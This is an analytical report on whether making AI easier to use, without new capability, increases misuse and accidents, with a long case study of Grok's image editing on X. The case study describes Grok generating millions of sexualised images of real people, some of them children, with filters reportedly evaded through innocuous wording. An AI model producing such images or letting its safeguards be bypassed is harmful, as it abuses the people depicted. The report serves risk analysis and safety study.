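# Does making AI easier to use change how often it causes harm?

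## Effort, capability and access: what is being asked

An AI system can become easier to use without gaining new abilities. Its developer might cut the price, drop a sign-up form, or replace an evening of programming with a single button. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether such changes affect how often AI causes harm. Some think that only new abilities matter, since anyone set on doing damage will put up with inconvenience. Others think that inconvenience stops most of the people who would otherwise do damage, so removing it would itself be a risk.

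The developer of an image model that can alter photographs can offer it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. To use the API, a person has to open a developer account, enter a payment card, copy a secret key, and write and debug a dozen lines of code. The developer can also put the same model behind a button under every photograph in a phone app. Both routes produce the same picture, but far more people will use the button. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release* that a simple interface opens a model to malicious users with few computer skills. They point to apps that wrap an image model in a purpose-made interface, which people have used to make sexual images of others without consent. Minors were among both the users and the victims.

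### Effort and the patience test

Effort is everything a user has to do, spend or put up with to use a product. It includes time, steps, money, learning and attention, such as having to sit and watch a program run. It also includes exposure to other people, such as giving a real name or asking a colleague for help with something one would rather not explain. Friction is the part of this effort that a product's design leaves in place or adds on purpose, such as a confirmation screen. It doesn't include the hour a user spends deciding what to ask for. Designers usually try to remove friction. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) collects cases where friction does some good. It gives Amazon's one-click ordering as a case where removing friction backfires, because losing the pause leads to impulsive purchases.

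Capability is what a system can produce for a user willing to spend whatever effort it takes. Access is whether a person is allowed or able to reach the system at all, so age limits and country blocks restrict access. Solaiman and colleagues use "access" more broadly. For them, a release makes a system available, and access covers what it takes in practice to use it, including hardware costs, interfaces, technical skill and waiting time, most of which this report counts as effort.

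A change can usually be classified by asking whether the same person, given patience, could already have got the same result from the same system. If so, the change lowered effort. If nobody could have got the result, it added capability. If others could have but this person could not, it widened access. The photo button is a change in effort for anyone able to follow a programming tutorial.

Price cuts are harder to classify. Somebody who now pays two dollars could have paid the old twenty, but larger sums can be a barrier. Meta let people download its language model Llama 3.1 405B, but Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run it on one's own premises cost $200,000 or more, even with the model in a lower-precision form. A student could not get that much money by being patient. Renting processors by the hour might get the student the same output, so the test has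 to use the cheapest route that existed. It also has to account for quantity. A fraudster who could afford one AI-written letter at the old price may not have been able to afford a hundred thousand, and if the fraud is only profitable at that volume, the old price put it out of reach.

Suppose that a task needs a skill that takes six years to acquire. Read literally, the test counts this as effort, because the person could spend six years learning the skill. But few people planning harm are likely to persist that long. If an existing model already gives the right answer to an expert who knows how to phrase the question, a new interface that draws out the same answer for a beginner leaves the model's capability unchanged. If a new model supplies the judgement the beginner lacks, AI companies count that as capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for AI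 that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. It has another for AI that can stand in for world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. If an agent can finish a task in six hours unattended, a patient user could get the same result from the same model in a chat window by copying each command across by hand, pasting back the output and asking what to do next. This would take days of tedious work, so the agent mostly saves the user's attention. The two methods are no longer equivalent when the task is urgent, for instance when an intruder has seconds to react before a defender closes a security hole. Working by hand also means that the user sees every command.

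A tool that joins five known steps into one comes closest to saving only effort, but it can also make a single attempt more likely to succeed. A person who gets each step right four times in five will get all five right in a single run only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With enough retries, a patient person will still succeed. But if a failed first attempt alerts the victim, there are no retries, and a tool that rarely fails then provides something that patience could not. OpenAI counts some tools of this kind as capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a middle tier for cyberattacks that covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating an operation from end to end.

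The line blurs in all of these cases because needing enough effort has much the same effect as being unable to do something. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Levels of Friction*, puts both on a single scale, from things that happen by default, through things that are legal but annoying, to things that are physically impossible. He argues that a large enough move along the scale changes the nature of an activity. In one of his examples, if AI does the paperwork for lawsuits, threats to sue that nobody used to take seriously become credible, although no one has gained a new legal right. One workable fix is to limit how much time and money the user is assumed to be willing to spend. An analyst might set the limit at a month and a thousand dollars, and count as new capability any result that would otherwise have required more. The limit is arbitrary, but it is explicit, so people can dispute it.

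### Misuse, accidents and the denominator

Misuse is harm that the user intends or knowingly accepts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it similarly, as cases where the user supplies the harmful objective and the system may follow its instructions perfectly. An accident is harm that the user did not intend, such as when somebody asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes the wrong one. By this definition, an agent that pursues its own aim against the wishes of the person running it also causes an accident, even if its behaviour looks deliberate.

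Lower effort affects misuse and accidents differently. People who want to cause harm can weigh the effort against what they want, so an easier method can lead them to try. Accidents are unintended, but easier tools can still cause more of them because people use the tools more often, for jobs they would once have done by hand, and check each step less closely. Easier tools can also prevent accidents by removing chances for error. Replacing five manual steps with a single tested command, for example, may leave a tired person only one chance to slip instead of five.

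Anyone who says a change made a system "safer" needs to specify whether they mean harm per use or total harm, because the same change can lower one while raising the other. Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use. Suppose that 1,000 people use a tool in a month and 10 of them misuse it, a rate of 1 per cent. After the developer makes the tool free, 10,000 people use it in a month and 40 misuse it. The rate has dropped to 0.4 per cent, and the developer can truthfully report that the product is safer per use, but if each misuse has one victim, there are four times as many victims. Similarly, a redesign that halves the accident rate but triples the number of uses results in 50 per cent more accidents.

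### Two starting positions

On the capability view, a determined offender is limited by what AI makes possible, not by how easy it is to use. Somebody who has spent months planning an attack will not give up over a sign-up form, and if one company's product is awkward, there is usually another, or a model to download. The view is most persuasive where a few people could do enormous damage. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and people who would attempt this are presumably rare and stubborn. Professional criminals may also hold back for reasons unrelated to convenience. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts considered how AI would change the number of attacks each group attempts in a year. Some expected more attacks because AI speeds up the slowest stages of the work. Others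 replied that each extra attempt also raises the chance of getting caught, and the experts disagreed outright about the effect of the most capable AI systems.

The small-obstacles view starts with everyone else. An early statement of it is Scott Alexander's 2009 essay *Beware Trivial Inconveniences*. On a visit to China, Alexander got round the state's internet censorship from a café with a free proxy, a relay that fetches blocked pages. Anyone able to follow a few instructions could have done the same. Alexander suggests the censors do not mind, because a little inconvenience deters people who are only casually curious, and those who persist mostly distrust the government already. Shops rely on something similar when they sell an $800 television with a $200 rebate, expecting that many buyers will never send in the form. Alexander's third case is a blog that accepted posts from anyone who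 emailed them to a moderator. Very few people did, but several dozen wrote once a new site let them post directly. Alexander had also held back, and attributed this partly to a social kind of effort, the awkwardness of seeming to claim equality with the blog's established writers.

Alexander's anecdotes are about people reading, shopping and blogging, none of whom was trying to hurt anyone, and he gives no measured rates. Applying them to crime or abuse requires an inference, which supporters justify by pointing to impulse. Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, wants the most widely used AI models to refuse harmful requests so that someone in a bad moment meets an obstacle before acting. He concedes that models willing to help will exist anyway, but thinks it is enough that billions of people do not have one as their everyday assistant. Mowshowitz goes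 further and doubts that "determined" is a fixed trait. He notes that a complete defence against a dedicated fraudster is impractical, so people settle for enough friction that the fraudster doesn't bother.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Alexander grants that motivated people get through, and the capability view is compatible with idle people being lazy. The dispute is over how much of a given harm comes from people with weak motives. That share will differ between a home-made virus and a faked nude of a classmate, which took only a few words to make when X offered image editing through its AI model, Grok. The two views also lead to different predictions about a product that becomes easier to use but no more capable. Harm should stay roughly flat on the capability view but rise on the small-obstacles view, with most of the new offenders being people who had never gone to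 the trouble before.

### What companies measure

AI companies have based their rules for severe risks on capability. They set out these rules in frontier safety frameworks, which specify which dangerous abilities would call for which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found capability thresholds in most of them. The approach goes back to Anthropic's first policy, from 2023. Such frameworks have since influenced statutes in California and New York and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", to which the company added a tier of "Tracked" levels in April 2026.

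OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds of this kind. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development too. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI found that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can discover previously unknown security holes and work out attacks that use them, against a wide range of well-defended targets and without a human directing each step. The threshold depends on what the model can do for a user who has those tools and that access, not on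 how many people have them.

There are partial exceptions. OpenAI lists "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" among the ways a model could enable attacks, and the effort an attack takes can be one of those barriers. Anthropic heads its table "Capability or usage threshold", and one row does depend on usage. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act on their own. A company could move towards that threshold without a better model, by making its agents convenient enough that staff hand them more of the work.

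The most careful proposal for measuring misuse comes from Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. By harmful capability uplift they mean the extra ability to cause harm that a determined user gets from a model, beyond what search engines, public documents and ordinary software already provide. They would measure it by giving a safe stand-in task to people working without AI, to the AI on its own, and to people working with the AI through the interface that real users get. The uplift ratio is

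U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI).

A ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people without AI score zero, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a novel capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. Published results have been modest and inconsistent. Their review reports that participants drafting plans to acquire bioweapons scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. In an OpenAI study of 100 people doing research tasks related to biological threats, the ratio was 1.15, which was not statistically significant.

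U compares a world with the model to a world without it, whereas the patience test compares two ways of reaching the same model. If a company replaces its developer interface with a button, U doesn't change as long as the participants had managed the developer interface well enough. Nor would it change if the button brought in ten times as many people, because everyone in an uplift experiment has already agreed to attempt the task. U can also mix effort with capability. Vaccaro and colleagues allow performance to be measured as a speed, such as items processed per minute, so a U of 5 may mean that people who could already do the job now do it in a fifth of the time. But they ask researchers to determine whether the AI supplies information that the person lacked or speeds up work that the person could have done more slowly.

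## How effort enters the rate of harm

An estimate of total harm needs a number that uplift experiments cannot supply: how many people would attempt the harmful task unprompted. For misuse over a period such as a year, the formula is

harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 200 fraudsters each make 50 attempts a year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2,000. The yearly damage is 200 × 50 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $200,000, and doubling any one of these factors doubles the total.

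The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, a security standard from an industry consortium, similarly separates how often somebody acts against a target from how often the action does damage. It lists three things that affect whether a person with the opportunity will act: what they think they would gain, how much effort they expect to need, and the risk of getting caught. Because people respond to the effort they expect, an advertisement could increase the number of attempts by telling them about a method that was already easy.

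### The SaferAI cyber models

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to put numbers into the formula. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts separately because AI could affect them for different reasons. It can make crime more attractive to newcomers and let existing criminals work faster.

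The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The simplest is an amateur tampering with an invoice to divert the payment, and the most sophisticated is a leading state's hackers stealing weapons designs. For each kind, the team first estimated the yearly damage without AI, using incident data and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

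Human experts answered that question for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The team invited 43 specialists, and nine took part. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them, and then estimate again. For every factor and benchmark task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. This takes weeks, so for the other eight scenarios the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists. For ransomware, which both the experts and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower.

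The team distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attempts (actors times attempts per actor). Target uplift is how far AI lets attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims. Target uplift has no simple formula, so the team compared pairs of scenarios that differed in the victim's size. For ransomware, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small firms but had little effect on the number attacking large ones. For sabotage of power networks, AI increased the number of attackers more for large utilities, but increased successful attacks more for small ones.

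In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025, since overtaken, than without AI. Which of the four factors contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. In the ransomware study, the experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 but a number of attackers has no upper limit. This is a problem for studying effort, which should have its largest effect on the number of people who attempt something. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

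The models also leave out ease of use. In them, attackers are assumed to have full access to whatever the AI can do, and only its capability varies. The experts' discussion suggests that making an AI system easier to use would leave some obstacles in place, because several of the barriers to becoming a ransomware criminal are not technical. For example, LockBit, a group that supplied ransomware to other criminals, asked those who wanted to join its programme for a deposit of one bitcoin.

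### Which factors effort can change

If capability stays the same, lower effort will mostly affect the first two factors. More people will think the act is worth the trouble, and those who already commit it can use the time they save to do it again. The chance of success can also rise when a tool removes steps where people make mistakes.

For criminals who want money, effort is a cost to set against income. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses this to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many of them have some weakness that an attacker could exploit. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the calculation as

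value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing it.

An app with 10,000 users probably takes less effort to break into than one with 10 million, but more than a thousandth as much, so criminals have mostly left small apps alone.

Carlini and colleagues also tested how price affects a crime that is already possible. They searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. A conventional scanner cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, but nearly a third of its hits were false alarms. A language model found over 600, and more than 95 per cent of its hits were correct, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. By their calculation, the language model was the better buy only if a password was worth more than 40 cents. A thief who expected to get 10 cents for each would use the scanner, but would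 switch if the model's price fell far enough, even if its abilities stayed the same.

Effort can also affect how much damage each successful attack does, by changing which victims are worth attacking. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models an attacker who weighs the cost of an attack against the value of the target. If each dollar buys a greater chance of success, some targets that used to be too expensive become worthwhile. The average damage goes up if these are well-defended companies and goes down if they are users of small apps, though in that case there are more victims.

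Accidents need a separate formula, since nobody decides to attempt one:

harm = sessions × dangerous actions per session × share not caught × damage per uncaught action.

A session is one stretch of work with the tool, and an action is dangerous if it would do damage unless stopped. Suppose that people run 10,000 sessions a month with an agent, that it takes one dangerous action in every 50 sessions, and that users stop 80 per cent of these in time. That makes 200 dangerous actions and 40 accidents a month. Suppose the developer then removes an approval step, so that use doubles and users stop only half of the dangerous actions. There are now 400 dangerous actions and 200 accidents a month, five times as many accidents as before, even though the agent is no more error-prone. If the convenience also encourages people to give the agent riskier work, the rate of dangerous actions per session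 rises too.

### A threshold model

To see how strongly effort might affect the number of attempts, suppose that each person has a limit on how much effort they would put into a particular harmful act. They attempt it if their limit is greater than c, the effort it takes. Both can be measured in minutes.

People's limits differ. A convenient assumption is that they follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that each extra minute puts off the same proportion of those who are still willing. The share of people who attempt the act is then

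exp(−c/m).

The elasticity is the percentage change in attempts for a 1 per cent change in effort. The logarithm of the share is −c/m. The elasticity is the slope of that logarithm with respect to the logarithm of c, which is also −c/m.

In this example, all the numbers are invented. A million casual people would spend 5 minutes on average trying to cause harm, and a thousand committed people would spend 600. The effort required falls from 30 minutes to 1.

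| Group | People | Mean limit (m) | Attempts at 30 minutes | Attempts at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | about 2,480 | about 818,700 |
| Committed | 1,000 | 600 minutes | 951 | 998 |

When the effort required falls from 30 minutes to 1 minute, casual attempts increase 330-fold and committed ones by 5 per cent. At 30 minutes, the elasticity is −6 for the casual group and −0.05 for the committed group. At 1 minute, the casual group's elasticity is only −0.2, because most of the people who could be tempted already have been. It is therefore risky to apply an elasticity measured at one level of effort to a large change. Multiplying the 97 per cent cut in effort by 6 would predict roughly a sevenfold increase in casual attempts, far below the 330-fold increase.

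Even if casual people make far more attempts, committed people may still cause most of the harm, depending on how much damage each attempt does. If the expected damage is 1 unit from a casual attempt and 100 units from a committed one, committed people cause 97 per cent of the harm when the act takes 30 minutes, but only 11 per cent when it takes 1 minute. Total harm rises about ninefold, nearly all of it due to casual people. If a committed attempt does 100,000 units of damage, committed people cause over 99 per cent of the harm in both cases. Total harm then rises by about 6 per cent, mostly from the 47 extra committed attempts. That increase may still be serious if the units are deaths. The two groups contribute equally to the increase when a committed attempt does about 17,300 times as much damage as a casual one.

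The result for casual people depends heavily on m, which nobody has measured for most harms. If they were willing to spend 10 minutes on average instead of 5, they would make about 49,800 attempts at the start, and the increase would be only 18-fold. The shape of the distribution matters too. If every casual person had a limit of exactly 5 minutes, cutting the effort from 30 minutes to 6 would make no difference, but cutting it from 6 to 4 would lead all one million of them to try.

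In the model, the benefit of the act is also certain. More realistically, a person would multiply the benefit by the chance of success before comparing it with the effort. A tool that joins five steps into one would then attract people both because it is quicker and because it is more likely to work. The SaferAI models omit this link, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect more actors when the odds are better.

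The threshold model has a precedent in work on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the time it takes to get round an AI assistant's safeguards is enough to dissuade people from misusing it. Its model combines expert estimates of how long novices would persist with a plan to cause large-scale harm and how their chance of success grows with the time they put in. Testers then measure how much time the safeguards add. Suppose novices need ten days with an unprotected assistant to have a one-in-ten chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another twenty. They would then need thirty days to reach the same chance, and many would give up before that.

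Clymer and colleagues fix the number of attempts and count only those on which a person spends more than two weeks, so their model excludes the casual group. In their model, effort reduces harm by making people give up partway, which lowers the chance of success, whereas in the threshold model people foresee the effort and never start. This difference affects what a company can observe, because its logs may record abandoned attempts but not people who never opened the app. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and the same is true of the threshold model.

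### Displacement

So far the act has had only one route. In practice, some of the people who use a newly easy tool would otherwise have done the same thing with another one. The displacement share, δ, is the fraction of a change in harm on one route that an opposite change on other routes offsets:

net change = gross change × (1 − δ).

If harm on one route rises by 1,000 units and falls by 300 on others, δ is 0.3 and the net increase is 700. The same formula applies when a route becomes harder and people leave it. A δ of 1 means that the change moved harm between routes without changing the total. δ can exceed 1 if people who leave the harder route turn to something worse. It is negative if harm on other routes moves in the same direction, for instance because people who learn a trick on an easy tool then use it elsewhere.

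The threshold model gives a rough idea of how δ might differ between the two groups. Suppose a rival tool already does the same job in 20 minutes. While the first tool takes 30 minutes, everyone willing uses the rival, about 18,300 casual people and 967 committed ones. When the first tool drops to 1 minute, they all switch to it, and newcomers raise the totals to 818,700 casual people and 998 committed ones. If each attempt does the same damage whichever tool people use, δ is about 0.02 for the casual group (18,300 of 818,700 attempts) and 0.97 for the committed group (967 of 998). The capability view and the small-obstacles view can therefore both be right about different people. Measuring real values of δ requires cases in which researchers could follow harm across several routes.

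### The argument as premises

The argument that easier use increases harm, even without new capability, has four premises. The misuse part relies on the first three, and the accident part on the last two.

1. Effort deters some harmful acts. The evidence against this would be a large drop in effort that left the number of harmful attempts where it was. People would have to know about the drop, since they cannot respond to a convenience they have never heard of.

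2. The people whom effort deters do not all get there another way. This is false if δ is close to 1, so that a rise in harm through the easier product comes with an equal fall elsewhere. One company's logs cannot settle the matter. Researchers would need to count victims regardless of which tool the offender had used.

3. Easier use does not bring an offsetting gain in safety. Sometimes it might, as when a single tested command replaces five manual steps. A convenient app could also draw people away from models they run on their own computers, where nobody filters requests or keeps records. If total harm fell after a product became easier, and nothing else could explain the fall, the premise would be wrong for that product. A fall in harm per use would not be enough.

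4. The steps that the developer removed were catching errors. To test this, researchers could plant mistaken but harmless actions in an agent's work and compare how many get through with the step and without it. If the numbers are the same, the step was only costing people time. Approval records alone are weaker evidence, since a user who approved every action may have seen only safe ones.

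## People with weak motives: Grok's image editing on X

Events on X, formerly Twitter, came close to testing the small-obstacles view around New Year 2026. Users could ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs that other people had posted, and within days they had made millions of sexualised pictures. The episode resembles a natural experiment, in which somebody makes a change for other reasons and researchers can compare what happened before and after. The comparison is messy here because the biggest drop in the effort required came months before the surge in pictures.

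### From four acts to one

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that making and spreading a fake sexual image of someone used to take four steps: finding a tool that would do it, getting and uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private, and posting it somewhere else. On X, a user only has to type a short request, because the tool is part of the site, the photograph is usually there already, and Grok posts the result as a public reply.

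This saves time and skill. It also removes the delay between making a picture and publishing it, when some people may have reconsidered. The design probably makes each picture more damaging too. For *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok in the last week of December. About 95 per cent were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. A woman whose photograph a stranger had altered could find the result directly under the original, where her friends and followers would also see it.

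*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) has the fullest timeline. Users could create images through the @Grok account from March 2025 and edit existing ones from about April. In July, xAI replaced the underlying model with one that better preserved people's faces. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, and by 28 December it was investigating sexual images made without consent. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. X restricted the @Grok account's image features to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ by a day), and on 14 January it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

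The button may not have caused the surge, although *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) dates the flood of complaints to its arrival. The button took users to Grok's own website, where their pictures stayed private unless they shared them. The public method, replying to a post and mentioning @Grok, had been available for about eight months and was no easier in January than in November. The main published counts cover only images that the @Grok account posted, so they mostly miss whatever people did with the button. The button could still have contributed to those counts by showing people that Grok could edit any picture on X.

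### How large was the rise?

The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images that Grok posted. The count rose 14-fold, from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts to more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out images of women and the other judged whether they were sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

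They did not publish a matching figure for the earlier nine days, so the growth in sexualised images is unknown, but it has a lower bound. Suppose that every one of the 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised. The increase would then be

1,800,000 / 311,762 ≈ 5.8.

The number of sexualised images therefore rose at least 5.8-fold. Classifier error could account for the whole rise only if the true share in January was about 7 per cent instead of 41.

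The real increase was probably closer to 14-fold. Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, and used a Google model to classify them. About 53 per cent showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 per cent of those showed women. Women in minimal attire therefore appeared in about 43 per cent of all the images, close to the Times figure for the following week. The definitions differ, and the sample may come mostly from the last two days of that period, when Grok was busiest. But if the share did stay about the same, total harm multiplied with little change in the harm per image.

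The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated a higher total. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and classified 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center believed Grok had made 4.6 million images in that time, which would mean about 3 million were sexualised. Sampling error is less than one percentage point for a random sample of that size, so the gap between 41 and 65 per cent must come mainly from what each team counted. The Center included men and children, and treated any revealing clothing, including swimwear, as sexual. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could move that estimate by about a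 fifth in either direction.

These totals don't measure the number of victims, because a user might have asked for a picture of themselves or of an invented character, and one person might appear in hundreds of images.

The 5.8-fold bound also applies only to images that Grok posted on X, and part of the rise may come from people switching from other tools. For switching to explain the whole rise, output elsewhere would have had to fall by about 1.5 million images in nine days. The only direct comparison comes from Genevieve Oh, who tracks deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people). *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports Oh's findings for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Grok was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the other top five websites for such content averaged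 79. That 79 could be the total for the five sites or the average for each. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats it as the total, which would make Grok's output about 85 times that of the five sites combined. If 79 is the average for each site, Grok's output was about 17 times their combined output.

Oh's comparison has two problems. The figure for X includes suggestive pictures, whereas the figure for the other sites covers only undressing. Oh also found that 85 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised, which implies fewer than 8,000 images of all kinds an hour. The Times count averages about 20,000, so Oh may have captured only part of the output. Even so, the dedicated sites look far too small for their users to account for the surge. The sites would have to have been posting thousands of images an hour before Christmas and then lost almost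 all of that traffic. This argument doesn't cover private "nudifier" apps, because nobody has counted the images people make with them and keep on their phones.

### Other explanations

Musk's example and the publicity that followed explain the timing of the surge better than ease of use does. The public method took the same effort on 30 December as on 2 January, so a drop in effort cannot have set off the surge. But more people knew about the method by then, and perhaps it seemed more acceptable. When the owner of a site jokes with a tool, users may reasonably conclude that he won't punish them for doing the same. Musk kept promoting Grok as the scandal grew. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which he celebrated Grok's features and user numbers. Still more people will have learned from news coverage that the abuse was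 possible.

But publicity and ease work together. In the threshold model of the previous section, publicity raises the number of people who consider the act, and effort determines how many of them go through with it. Many people may not have reacted to the easier method in April because they had never heard of it. If Musk had instead drawn attention to something that took an evening of programming, it is hard to believe that millions of images would have followed within nine days. Requests were also increasing before Musk joined in, and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes an escalation throughout December.

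Free access cannot explain the timing either. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that X had offered the image features free, with daily limits, since their introduction. Free access may explain much of the size, though. That largely fits the small-obstacles view, since price is part of effort, but it leaves open which obstacle mattered.

Weak safeguards are a more serious alternative explanation for the surge, because other companies' chatbots were also easy to use. ChatGPT refused to put real people in sexualised clothing when Bloomberg tested it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) found that xAI had launched Grok's image tool "without proper safeguards". xAI and X told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had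 got round their filters by using innocent-looking words, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked. Either way, ease of use would not have caused the surge if Grok had refused the requests. The episode is therefore evidence about making a poorly guarded tool easier to use, and may be weak evidence about doing the same to a well-guarded one.

Of the possible explanations for the surge, a change of model would most weaken the small-obstacles view, because the surge would then be due to new capability. The last model change in the commissioner's timeline was in July, five months before the surge. The new model may well have made the pictures more tempting by keeping faces recognisable, but the surge did not follow until December. The timeline relies partly on what the companies told the commissioner, so an unannounced update in December remains possible. As far as anyone has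 documented, though, a patient user could have got the same pictures from the same system in the autumn.

### The paywall and the block

The restriction to paying subscribers is a better test of effort than the surge, because publicity was at its height when the restriction began and X announced no new model at that time. Users now had to pay and link their account to a payment method, which some may have disliked more than the price. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay for that status, made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78 per cent.

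The content of the pictures changed too. About half of the images AI Forensics sampled from before the restrictions showed someone in minimal attire, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those from 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics attributes the drop to new safeguards. X announced its block on revealing edits only on 14 January, so X may have started filtering before the announcement. Another possible explanation for the drop is that people who pay for X ask for different pictures. The paywall and the filters came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

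To measure what was left, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of those. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. One of the researchers then read every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations with retrievable images. Excluding 57 in which the user appeared to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94 per cent.

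The studies measured different things, so their figures of a half, a tenth and 3 per cent don't show that abuse fell.

| Study | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images showing anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Images of women that a model judged sexual | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Images of anyone in a sexual pose or revealing clothing | 65% |
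| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | Images showing anyone in minimal attire | under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations with an explicit request for a sexualised image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 2.94–3.05% |

For both its figures, AI Forensics counted pictures by what they showed, regardless of who asked for them or why, so an invented character in a swimsuit would count. Fontana and colleagues counted whole conversations instead of single images, and required an explicit request, a real person and a result that matched. Their test would probably have given a figure well below 53 per cent for the December pictures, but nobody has tried it. They have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the rate went up or down. The drop from about half to under 10 per cent is the only comparison in which the same organisation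 used a similar measure before and after the restrictions.

Grok may also have been making fewer public images of any kind. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning @Grok asked for an image. In February and March, only 2.5 per cent of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected contained an image. The first figure counts requests and the second counts results, so part of the difference may be requests that produced no image.

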